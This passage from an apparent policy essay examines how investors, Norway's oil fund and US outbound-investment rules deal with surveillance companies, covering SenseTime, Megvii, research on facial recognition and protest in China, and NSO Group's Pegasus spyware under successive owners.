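In its mandate for the committee, quoted by Wergeland and Lydersen, the government warned that the fund could not easily remain a global index fund if it were unable to own the world's largest companies. The Norwegian Government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warned that foreigners may see the fund's decisions as Norwegian foreign policy and react to them as such. It also listed democratic erosion among the things that could reduce the fund's returns. Because the fund owns part of the whole world economy, Norway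 has a financial reason to care about the spread of tyranny, though that reason is a weak guide to decisions about any single company.

The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026. It said the fund should still try to avoid companies that pose an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious ethical breaches or being responsible for them. But NHH explains that the Council would only assess this risk and would no longer recommend a response. Norges Bank would decide how to respond, and as a general rule it would try to influence a company before excluding it. According to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026), financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones.

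Under these rules the Council could have made the same findings about Cognyte, but Norges Bank would probably have begun by talking to the company. As a voting shareholder, the bank might have got better answers than the Council did, though it might also have spent another year receiving superficial ones.

The proposals could matter more for large technology companies. Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, notes that Norges Bank would have to consider whether the fund would remain broadly diversified after an exclusion, and how strongly the company's home country might retaliate. A few American technology companies make up a large part of the world's stock markets, and their government can threaten tariffs. Schjerva, who works for the public affairs firm Rud Pedersen, calls the result "too big to exclude". The committee set no size threshold for this consideration.

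He is right that two companies could commit the same wrong and be treated differently because one is bigger. The committee can reply that cost is a legitimate consideration, as Lepora and Goodin accept, and that the fund pays for Norwegian schools and pensions. That reply works better for diversification than for retaliation, because if threats change the fund's decisions, powerful governments have a reason to make more of them. A government moving towards tyranny could use such threats to protect its own suppliers.

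According to Schjerva, the committee also proposed that companies should not normally be excluded for selling generic products that a customer uses for serious abuses. This would presumably protect a company like Caterpillar, which sells similar bulldozers to builders everywhere, and probably a camera maker that sells standard models through dealers. It should not protect Cognyte, which customised its software and trained the people using it, or a company that designs a surveillance system for Xinjiang.

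Such an exception is sensible for a hardware shop, which is not complicit in every burglary committed with its crowbars, but it fits AI badly. A developer may sell the same general-purpose language model to a hospital for summarising medical notes and to a secret police force for searching intercepted messages. If "generic" describes only the product, the exception protects a developer that knows exactly what the police are doing. The Council's older test, whether the company knew and did nothing, would suit this case much better.

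The committee also proposes letting the fund invest in nuclear-weapons makers from Norway's allies that are recognised as nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which are the United States, Britain and France. This is a defensible judgement about who can be trusted with a dangerous technology today, but it assumes that these allies will remain trustworthy. People who fear that a democracy could become a tyranny worry that this assumption is wrong.

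Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the report would go out for consultation before the government made a proposal (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). The Socialist Left Party called the suspension of the Council's advice a mistake, while the Progress Party said the fund should not be an instrument of foreign policy.

The trade union confederation LO (2026) reports that Stoltenberg has told it the framework from 2027 will be based on the UN's principles on business and human rights and the OECD's guidelines for companies. Under the UN principles, a company should use whatever influence it has to reduce harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm. A maker of generic software would therefore have to act on what it learned about an abusive customer, even if Norges Bank kept its shares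 in the company.

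## Foreign money in Chinese facial recognition and the US investment ban

Norway's exclusions apply to a single fund, but since January 2025 the United States has banned all its citizens and companies from making certain investments in Chinese AI, including AI for mass surveillance. By then American money had already helped build SenseTime and Megvii, two of China's best-known facial-recognition companies.

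### Who invested in SenseTime and Megvii

Both companies sell software that finds a face in an image and compares it with faces in a database. A phone can use it to recognise its owner, and police can use it to search footage from thousands of cameras for one person.

Mac (2019) reported for BuzzFeed News in *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China’s Surveillance State* that Princeton University and CalPERS, the largest public pension plan in the United States, were among the institutions that had helped fund the two companies. China was then watching some 11 million people from Muslim minorities. According to an excerpt of the report reprinted by Slashdot, China had detained more than a million of them since 2017, identifying them partly with the companies' software.

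Most of these institutions probably never chose to invest in either company. TechNode's *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China’s Surveillance State* (2019) reports that MIT, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Alaska Retirement Board were limited partners in private-equity funds that had invested in the two companies. A limited partner commits money to a fund and leaves the choice of companies to the fund's managers. About a dozen other institutions, including Duke University and the Mayo Clinic, had invested through a Chinese venture capital firm. BuzzFeed estimated that such intermediaries put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into the two companies, but that total includes money from the intermediaries' other clients.

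Other foreign investors put in much more. The American firms Silver Lake and Tiger Global joined a $620 million funding round for SenseTime in 2018. SoftBank's Vision Fund, whose largest outside backer was Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owned almost 15% of SenseTime by 2021. Megvii raised $750 million in 2019 from investors that included a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund and the Australian bank Macquarie. Nearly all of this money went to the companies themselves, whereas pension funds later bought Palantir stock from other shareholders.

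A limited partner who learns that a fund has bought into a surveillance company can do little about it, because private-equity funds usually lock up their clients' money for about ten years. An endowment has far more influence before it signs, when it can negotiate the right to opt out of certain kinds of investment. The institutions in BuzzFeed's report could fairly say they had not known about SenseTime, but they had agreed to an arrangement in which they were unlikely to find out.

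Human Rights Watch linked Megvii's code to a police app in Xinjiang but later withdrew the finding. Biometric Update's *Investment in Chinese biometrics firms Megvii and SenseTime by U.S. institutions* described the company as cleared of that allegation. In December 2020, however, a Huawei document surfaced showing that Huawei and Megvii had tested a camera system with a "Uyghur alarm" in 2018. An investor who had relied on the correction would have misjudged the company.

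### What happened after the sanctions

In October 2019 the US government put SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and others on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling them technology without a licence but did not stop anyone from owning their shares. Some large US public pension funds held Hikvision shares, and at least two of them said they were reviewing or monitoring the matter, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA government's widened blacklist on Chinese tech companies prompts pension funds* (2019). Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Tom Suozzi had already called for scrutiny of American investments in SenseTime and Megvii, as BuzzFeed News reported in *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech*.

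On 10 December 2021, the day SenseTime was due to price its shares for a Hong Kong listing, the US Treasury barred Americans from buying them. It said the company had developed software to identify a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime denied the accusation and postponed the listing, then excluded American buyers and raised about $740 million before the end of the month. Chinese investors, several of them state-backed, had agreed in advance to buy about two-thirds of the shares. In the Guardian's *US sanctioned China’s top facial recognition firm over Uyghur concerns* (2022), Louisa Greve of the Uyghur Human Rights Project nonetheless called the ban "a huge leap in leverage" because it reached pension funds, endowments and ordinary savers.

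SenseTime's share price fell by almost half in one day in June 2022, when early investors became free to sell, and its revenue dropped by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023. Chinese cities were also cutting their spending on surveillance systems, so the sanctions may explain only part of these declines. By 2024 SenseTime earned most of its revenue from generative AI. Megvii, which came under the same investment ban a few days after SenseTime, had abandoned a listing in Hong Kong and applied for one in Shanghai. It withdrew that application in 2024.

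### Whether others would have supplied the money

SenseTime's listing is unusually good evidence on replaceability because the US government excluded American buyers at the last minute and others took their place within three weeks. In the earlier formula, r was close to 1 for American money in December 2021.

It was probably lower when the companies were young. A Chinese state fund led Megvii's $460 million round in 2017, so state money was available even then, but a state fund that rescues one company has less to spend on the next. American investors may also bring things that are harder to replace than cash. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) mention the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed. A well-known backer can introduce a start-up to customers, help it recruit engineers and reassure the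 next investor. Nobody has measured how much of this help SenseTime and Megvii received.

The Chinese state also supported the industry as a customer. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues counted 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 companies in the study had such contracts, with an average of more than 25 each.

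The police would have kept buying facial recognition from some company without American investors. But SenseTime lost money for years, so it needed capital as well as customers, and foreign investors supplied a good deal of that capital. American money probably helped the leading companies grow somewhat faster.

### How unrest leads police to buy facial recognition

*AI-tocracy*, which four economists published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, offers the best evidence on whether facial recognition software strengthens an autocracy. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with government purchasing records and each company's registered software. They then compared prefectures, the administrative areas below a province, quarter by quarter.

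Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When a prefecture had roughly 18 more incidents of unrest in a quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed about 0.7 more contracts the following quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, which suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it.

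This pattern could still be misleading, because a city where incomes are changing quickly might have both more protests and more money for its police. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to look for unrest whose cause was unrelated to police budgets. A thunderstorm may keep people at home, for example, while hardship after extreme weather may lead them to protest.

Weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest, so the economists combined 18 local weather measurements with a record of whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day. They used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. They found that police bought more after the unrest that these combinations predicted, and the effect was larger than before, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

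The method works only if weather has no effect on police purchases except through unrest. A flood might also affect purchases by ruining local businesses and reducing tax revenue. But the results hardly changed when the economists accounted for local income and government revenue, and weather alone, without the record of unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

Police forces also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This supports the earlier suggestion that a ruler with such tools needs fewer people for surveillance.

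### Whether the software reduces protest

Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder. Police with the most facial recognition often had it because their areas were prone to unrest, so a simple comparison could make the software look like a cause of protest. The economists instead compared how prefectures responded to the same kind of weather. If the software suppresses protest, weather that favours unrest should lead to less unrest where the police already have a lot of facial recognition.

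An extra standard deviation of past police purchases cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have produced 100 more incidents across many prefectures would have produced about 75. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, perhaps because someone still has to recognise the faces in the footage.

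Although the weather varied randomly, the software was not randomly assigned to police forces. A force that bought a lot of it may also have recruited more informers or made arrests more quickly. The economists tested several explanations of this kind. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference to unrest, so the result does not simply reflect local enthusiasm for new technology. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and the result held when they accounted for police hiring. They could not measure every other form of repression.

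The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Censorship is another concern, because software that helps the police hide protests would look in the data like software that prevents them. However, the economists found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive the authorities consider them, and their counts were close to Radio Free Asia's.

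Earlier research suggests the same. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, examined Chinese counties as they introduced digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its most determined opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

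*AI-tocracy* supports Caplan's view that surveillance helps a regime root out dissent, but it does not test his doubt that surveillance makes totalitarian rule last longer. Fewer incidents in a quarter may mean the regime is safer, but data on street protests do not cover the secret sceptics inside the ruling party, who worried Caplan most. The economists write that they do not think AI is the main reason for China's stability.

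### What police contracts did for the companies

The second half of *AI-tocracy* reports that a company produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, in the two years after winning its first contract from police in a prefecture with recent unrest. It made more software for both the government and private customers. Before the contract, its output had followed the same trend as other companies' output.

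Any government contract might help a company, if only by giving it useful connections. The economists therefore compared the police suppliers with companies that had won contracts from schools, hospitals or public banks in places with as much unrest, and the police suppliers still produced more. Police contracts can give a company money and access to huge collections of images, and the company can use what it learns in products for shops and offices.

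This weakens the defence a venture fund could offer that it backed SenseTime for its phone and retail software and disliked the police work. If police contracts help to produce the retail software, the fund's profits depend partly on those contracts. The study doesn't show the reverse, that selling to shops improves a company's police software, although that seems likely.

The companies' chance of starting to export also rose by 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points compared with companies that had won other government contracts. Only 1% of the companies with such police contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021, so the increase is large, but the finding depends on very few exporters.

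### Who buys surveillance AI from abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than other countries. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import it, and to choose a Chinese supplier. They are especially likely to buy from China after unrest at home, much as Chinese police do. In the 2023 version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues reported similar results and found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced Chinese technology.

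Political institutions in the importing countries tended to decline at about the same time, but that does not show that the software caused the decline. A president who is already dismantling the courts may also want facial recognition, and would go on dismantling them without it. The economists had no equivalent of the Chinese weather data to separate these explanations. Their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, nevertheless argues that governments should regulate this trade as they regulate trade in other products that harm people outside the countries that buy and sell them. Caution is reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence that surveillance imports create autocracies is much weaker than the evidence that Chinese police use the software to control protest.

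### What China can show about a democracy in decline

Every prefecture in *AI-tocracy* had the same ruling party, and none had a court that could overrule it or an opposition that could win an election. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about how democracies end. An elected leader who wants to stay in power permanently usually has to defeat judges, rival parties and journalists first. Facial recognition is of little use against a constitutional court, and the leader may be popular enough to face few large protests in the meantime.

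Facial recognition becomes more useful to a leader who cancels or steals an election and then faces crowds in the streets. The Chinese results suggest that the software would help suppress the protests, and that earlier police purchases would matter, since the study measured the effect of purchases from previous quarters. A democracy's police may buy facial recognition to catch burglars. *From Democracies to Autocracies* cites British government guidance that describes live facial recognition as a way to catch high-harm offenders, alongside research on repression in Xinjiang. If the government becomes authoritarian, the new rulers inherit a working system, as the German occupiers did in the Netherlands.

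They may not get the same results from it. Identifying protesters deters people only if those identified suffer for it. In China that threat is credible. Where judges still release peaceful demonstrators, being photographed at a rally does a person little harm, so a ruler would have to weaken the courts as well. The software is probably most dangerous in countries that have already lost some legal protections, and least dangerous where judges can order the police to delete the images.

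### What the US investment rule bans

The American rule grew out of an order that President Biden signed in August 2023. It covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and applies to Americans and American companies anywhere in the world. Besides buying shares, it covers joint ventures, some loans and some stakes in foreign funds. U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) sorts investments in Chinese AI developers into those that are illegal and those that the investor must report within 30 days of completing them:

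| What the Chinese company develops | Treatment |
|---|---|
| AI designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or which the company intends for such use | Banned |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Banned |
| Other AI designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Report |
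| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Report |
| Other AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report |

An investment that an American would otherwise only have to report is illegal if the company is on the Entity List or certain other blacklists. SenseTime and Megvii are on the Entity List, so the rule would stop an American venture fund from investing in Megvii today, even if Megvii promised to sell only to shops.

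The rule doesn't define mass surveillance, but it gives examples of features that could be used for it: "mining text, audio, or video; image recognition; location tracking; or surreptitious listening devices". It doesn't say how many people a system must watch to qualify, or whether a court order makes a difference. Much therefore depends on what the company designed the software for and what it intends. An investor who avoids asking can still violate the rule, because it also covers facts that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have revealed. It also treats evasive answers from the company as a warning sign.

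Computing thresholds are a poor way to find surveillance companies. Suppose a facial-recognition model needs 25 billion operations to process an image and three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 40 million images, twenty times over, takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than a thousandth of the threshold for a required report and less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold for a ban. The thresholds are meant to catch large general-purpose models, so the rules must rely almost entirely on the test of intended use to cover facial recognition.

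The rule also leaves open much of the route that universities and pension funds used. It exempts most purchases of listed shares, although a separate ban covers the shares of blacklisted companies such as SenseTime. A limited partner may still invest in a foreign fund if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use its money for deals the rule covers. Such a contract is a sensible safeguard for a single endowment, but the fund can put the endowment's dollars into other deals and use another client's dollars to invest in a surveillance company.

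### The 2025 law and the proposal to ban all Chinese AI

In December 2025 Congress put the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. Congress said it wanted to keep American money away from technology that served adversaries' militaries, "surveillance states, and human rights abuses". Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) explain in *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* that the law also authorises the president to sanction certain Chinese companies with significant operations in surveillance technology, and requires Americans to sell their holdings in companies on Treasury's list of Chinese military companies. They did not expect the law to have a major effect on American investment abroad. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the law kept the exemptions for listed shares and for some limited partners.

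On 22 October 2026, Treasury proposed rules for carrying out the law that go much further. They would ban investment in any Chinese company that develops any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". This would remove the present distinctions between banned and reportable AI, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the technology is moving too fast for a single computing threshold to identify advanced models. The proposal would also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but it would still exclude stock purchases, as Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*.

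The proposal would also close a gap involving Chinese companies that move their legal home abroad. Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese person could direct its management or if its main business activities were in China.

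The proposed rule is not yet in force. Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The 2025 rule applies in the meantime, and the new one would not be retroactive, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

A complete ban would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to prove what a company intended its software for. But it would be much less focused on surveillance. It would treat a Chinese start-up that diagnoses crop diseases the same as one that finds Uyghurs in a crowd, and refusing police work would not make a Chinese company eligible for American investment.

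### Why the rule ignores surveillance companies at home

A legal ban can reduce a company's funding far more than a single investor's refusal can. Suppose American investors want to put $500 million into a Chinese company. If one of them withdraws $10 million and others replace 99% of it, the company ends up $100,000 short. If the law keeps all of them out and investors from elsewhere replace 80% of the total, it ends up $100 million short. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whom Wiseman and Tang quote, thinks "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". SenseTime's listing suggests a ban has little effect once the Chinese state backs a company. It is more likely to matter for young companies that the state hasn't yet noticed.

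The U.S. Treasury received only about 100 reports in the first 21 months, on semiconductors as well as AI. That figure is weak evidence of whether the rule works, since it leaves out the banned deals that investors never attempted.

The rule applies only to listed countries, so an American fund may invest in a company that sells the same facial recognition to police in Texas. It may also invest in a company from an unlisted country that supplies an unlisted autocracy. Norway's Council on Ethics could use the same test to object to Hikvision's contracts in Xinjiang and Cognyte's customers in South Sudan, but the American rule would cover only Hikvision.

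Part of this difference is justified. Congress can regulate the FBI and American courts can restrain the police, but neither has power over the police in Xinjiang, so cutting off money is one of the few tools available there. A democracy also has legitimate uses for many of these products. The programme's legal purpose is to protect national security from foreign governments, so protecting Americans from their own government is outside its scope.

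But Congress has not used its other powers to set general limits on how American police may use facial recognition, although some states and cities have set their own. If Congress applied the rule's list of surveillance features to American companies, the list would cover many police contractors, including some that pension funds routinely hold.

The American rule makes sense for someone whose main fear is a Chinese victory in AI. It offers much less to someone who shares Thiel's suspicion that the United States could become the centre of a world state. That person would want limits that depend on what a system does and who can stop its misuse, and that apply to both countries.

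## Owners who promised safeguards at NSO Group and AnyVision

The American rule is meant to keep money away from surveillance companies in China. For companies elsewhere, some investors propose that a responsible owner should buy and improve them. Palantir's outside shareholders could not test this idea because they had no hope of winning a vote. The London private-equity firm Novalpina Capital had the power to test it after taking control of NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the spyware Pegasus, in 2019.

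A government agency with a licence for NSO's Pegasus spyware picks a phone number, and the spyware breaks into that phone, sometimes without the owner tapping on anything. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) explains that the operator can then read encrypted messages, look through photos and secretly switch on the microphone and camera. Unlike a wiretap, Pegasus also gives the operator access to years of old messages, though NSO compares the two because customers use Pegasus on one chosen phone at a time.

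### What Novalpina promised

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, first discovered NSO's Pegasus spyware in 2016, when someone tried to use it on Ahmed Mansoor, a democracy activist in the United Arab Emirates. The American private-equity firm Francisco Partners owned NSO from 2014 to 2019, according to Amnesty International, Privacy International and SOMO's *Operating from the Shadows* (2021). It then sold the company to NSO's founders, who had Novalpina's backing. By then, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Novalpina Capital buys spyware co. NSO Group, commits to greater transparency* (2019), Citizen Lab had published 11 reports on the use of NSO's spyware against human rights defenders and others. Novalpina listed many of Citizen Lab's publications among the material it had studied before buying.

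When Novalpina Capital (2019) wrote to its critics on 15 May 2019, it owned about two-thirds of NSO's holding company and had appointed most of the board. In the letter, it promised to bring NSO into line with the UN's principles on business and human rights, and to disclose as much as it could within the limits of the law, public safety and commercial confidentiality. A board committee would be able to order audits, commission independent investigations, veto decisions and instruct managers. In a joint letter a month earlier, Human Rights Watch (2019) and other groups had welcomed the commitment to the UN principles and urged Novalpina to deliver on it.

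Novalpina also defended NSO as Lonsdale defends Palantir, by pointing to careless rivals. It wrote that if Israel revoked NSO's export licence, other suppliers might take the company's place, and that none of them had shown any interest in the UN principles.

Novalpina's ownership started badly. WhatsApp later sued NSO over Pegasus attacks on about 1,400 of its users, which it dated to April and May 2019, just before Novalpina signed its letter. The new owner had had little time to change anything, so the following two years are a fairer test of its ownership.

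### How much the owner could find out

Novalpina reported that NSO had investigated a very limited number of complaints. In almost all of them, NSO had concluded that no customer had targeted the person or that one had done so lawfully. In a few others, it had moved to stop the customer from using its technology. But Novalpina had learned this from "extensive interviews with NSO management". It wrote that the underlying files were secret and that showing them to anyone without a security clearance was illegal. Novalpina therefore seems to have relied on the managers it was supposed to supervise.

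NSO Group's managers said they couldn't see much either. The company's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) maintains that NSO does not operate Pegasus and cannot see how customers use it unless they grant access. Its contracts require customers to grant that access when NSO investigates suspected misuse. According to a response from NSO Group, customers must also notify the company of potential misuse, but a security service that spies on journalists is unlikely to report itself.

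NSO nevertheless said that allegations of misuse over the previous three years amounted to less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers had used Pegasus. That figure covers only cases in which people found out, and most victims of an invisible attack never do. Among the 1,400 WhatsApp users, Citizen Lab identified more than 100 journalists, human rights defenders and other members of civil society, or about 7%. The two figures measure different things, and those 1,400 people may not have been typical targets. But the WhatsApp figure is a much better guide to misuse because it comes from a case in which someone outside NSO had a list of the targets.

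Critics also dispute that NSO can see little of what its customers do. WhatsApp argued in court in 2024 that NSO operates the spyware itself, which NSO denied. Amnesty International says NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitors customers' systems. On 2 December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what Poland's previous government had collected by eavesdropping on him and others. Starks (2026) reports in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* that NSO did not respond to requests for comment. Tusk's allegation is not proof, since he is both a target of the surveillance and a rival of the party he blames for it.

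Neither version helps Novalpina much. If the critics are right, NSO could have looked for misuse, and Novalpina, as its owner, could have demanded the results. If NSO is right, Novalpina had promised to prevent misuse even though nobody at NSO could see how customers used the product.

### The customers NSO refused and cut off

By mid-2021 NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries and a list of more than 55 countries to which it would not sell. A committee of three NSO officials and two from Novalpina reviewed proposed deals, and the Novalpina members or NSO's general counsel could potentially block or slow some of them, according to The Jerusalem Post. The committee had no members from outside the two firms. Between May 2020 and April 2021, NSO turned down about 15% of new opportunities to sell Pegasus because of human rights concerns.

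NSO's reports and TechCrunch's *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* give these figures:

| Period | Business NSO said it had refused | Customers NSO said it had cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-2021 | Over $300 million | Five since 2016 |
| 2022–2023 | No comparable total | Six suspended or terminated, losing $57 million in revenue |
| 2024 | Over $20 million | One, after three investigations |
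| 2025 | No figure | No figure |

Cognyte never gave Norway's Council on Ethics anything like this much detail. NSO's reviews probably kept Pegasus away from some abusive governments, and an owner with no interest in human rights might have approved those sales. But some of the opportunities NSO refused might never have become sales, and Israel's defence ministry, which must approve NSO's exports, might have blocked others. NSO does not name its customers, so outsiders can't tell whether it cut off the worst ones.

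NSO also resumed work with at least one customer it had cut off, according to the *New York Times*. The paper reported in July 2021 that NSO had cancelled its Saudi contract in 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and had resumed work there in 2019, under its new owners and with the Israeli government's encouragement. If the report is right, one of the most important decisions a responsible owner could have made went the wrong way in Novalpina's first year of ownership.

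Amnesty International (2021) and other groups wrote that it was still unclear whether the promised audits had begun or whether an independent party would carry them out. NSO called its 2021 transparency report the first of a yearly series but published the second two and a half years later. In *NSO Group’s new transparency report is “another missed opportunity”*, Danna Ingleton of Amnesty complained that the 2021 report read "more like a sales brochure" and ignored the question of remedies for victims.

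### Journalists, dissidents and a Polish election

On 18 July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO published its first report, a consortium of news organisations began publishing findings from a leaked list of some 50,000 phone numbers. The reporters believed NSO's customers had selected the numbers as being of interest. They belonged to activists, journalists, politicians and at least ten heads of state or government, including Emmanuel Macron of France, according to OCCRP's *Israel*. NSO denied that it was a list of Pegasus targets. A number's presence on the list does not prove that the phone was hacked, but Amnesty's laboratory found traces of a successful or attempted infection on 37 of the 67 phones it examined.

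NSO had offered some reassurance that most of its customers were in the European Union or the OECD, a club of mainly rich democracies. Poland belongs to both. Krzysztof Brejza ran the main opposition party's campaign for Poland's 2019 parliamentary election, and Citizen Lab found that his phone had been hacked 33 times that year. In December 2026, Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, alleges that a former national prosecutor received weekly reports on the private conversations of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and former ally of the then-ruling party who had become its critic. The party has denied using the spyware unlawfully.

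Pegasus matters to the larger question about tyranny because it can read a colleague's private messages, which street cameras can't. It might therefore expose secret sceptics inside a ruling party, the group Caplan was most concerned about. Spying on an opponent's campaign manager can also help a party stay in office, although Polish voters removed their government in 2023 despite its use of Pegasus.

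### Pension money, debt and the blacklist

Much of Novalpina's money came from public employees. In 2017, two years before the NSO deal, Oregon's pension fund committed $233 million, roughly a fifth of Novalpina's fund of about €1 billion. Public funds in Alaska and Britain also invested. Like the American universities whose money reached SenseTime, Oregon left the choice of companies to fund managers.

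Novalpina's fund broke up in the summer of 2021, mainly because its three partners had fallen out. The investors removed them and put the American consultancy Berkeley Research Group in charge of the fund, including its majority stake in NSO. In 2022 the consultancy complained that NSO's management was hardly cooperating with it, and it considered the stake worthless. Teachers and firefighters in Oregon, whose money had helped to buy the spyware company, had probably lost their investment.

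In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that already included SenseTime and Megvii. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) reports that NSO also received a "presumption of denial", meaning officials will normally refuse American companies permission to supply it. Early in 2022 Israel limited exports of tools like NSO's to about 30 democracies, leaving out the United Arab Emirates and India, and NSO lost many customers.

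The Israeli limits also bear on whether rivals would have taken NSO's place. Novalpina had warned that they would, but the limits applied to Israeli rivals too, and the spyware makers Candiru and Quadream had to sell their assets or close. Suppliers outside Israel could still compete, but the limits restrained a whole national industry, which no owner of a single company could have done. Israeli export policy is not a human rights safeguard, however. Israel had previously blocked a sale of Pegasus to Ukraine for fear of harming its relations with Russia, according to a *New York Times* report that OCCRP cites.

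The debt from Novalpina's buyout made all this harder to survive. NSO owed about $500 million after the purchase and had to service it from its own sales. At an illustrative interest rate of 10%, that would cost $50 million a year. The six customers whom NSO suspended or terminated in 2022 and 2023 had been worth $57 million, so cutting off a few abusers could cost it as much as a year's interest. The *Financial Times* reported in 2022 that NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, had proposed going back to "elevated risk" customers when the company was running out of cash, and that the consultants whom the investors had brought in to clean up objected. These consultants did stand in the way of dangerous sales on an owner's behalf, but they had no five-year plan to make NSO more valuable.

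### The WhatsApp ruling and the American buyers

In May 2025, a California jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages in its lawsuit against NSO. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, found this excessive and cut it to about $4 million, but she also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO minded the order far more than the damages. It appealed in November and called the ruling "catastrophic" (Smalley, 2025, *USA*).

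A group of American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds had bought control of NSO the month before. The company said the investors had put in "tens of millions of dollars", according to SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025). Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair* reports that the deal erased $600 million of debt and left the three founders with no shares. Friedman, who was President Trump's ambassador to Israel, wants to get NSO off the blacklist and sell to American agencies, according to Smalley's *Former Trump official named NSO Group executive chairman*.

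These owners have conflicting motives. They need Washington's goodwill, which they could lose in another scandal. With the debt gone, they can also better afford to lose a customer. But NSO hopes the United States and Israel will relax their restrictions on spyware sales, which would give it a chance to win back business outside the 30 approved democracies.

The first public evidence from their time as owners is discouraging. Citizen Lab confirmed that someone had infected a Serbian student activist's iPhone with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, found that attackers had targeted 14 people, including a member of parliament, with various kinds of spyware. "NSO spent a decade promising reform," John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab said in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026).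 The researchers could not establish who had operated Pegasus, and the new owners had controlled the company for only a few months. NSO says that it halts any abuse it discovers, but the student cannot check whether it has acted in this case.

Secrecy has also made the court order hard to enforce. In June 2026, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). A Meta engineer had found 23 accounts with patterns that the company associated with NSO. Hamilton denied the request in October for lack of clear and convincing evidence (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). WhatsApp had withheld details of its detection methods because spyware makers could learn from them, a choice the judge called a "calculated risk".

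### Microsoft's minority stake in AnyVision

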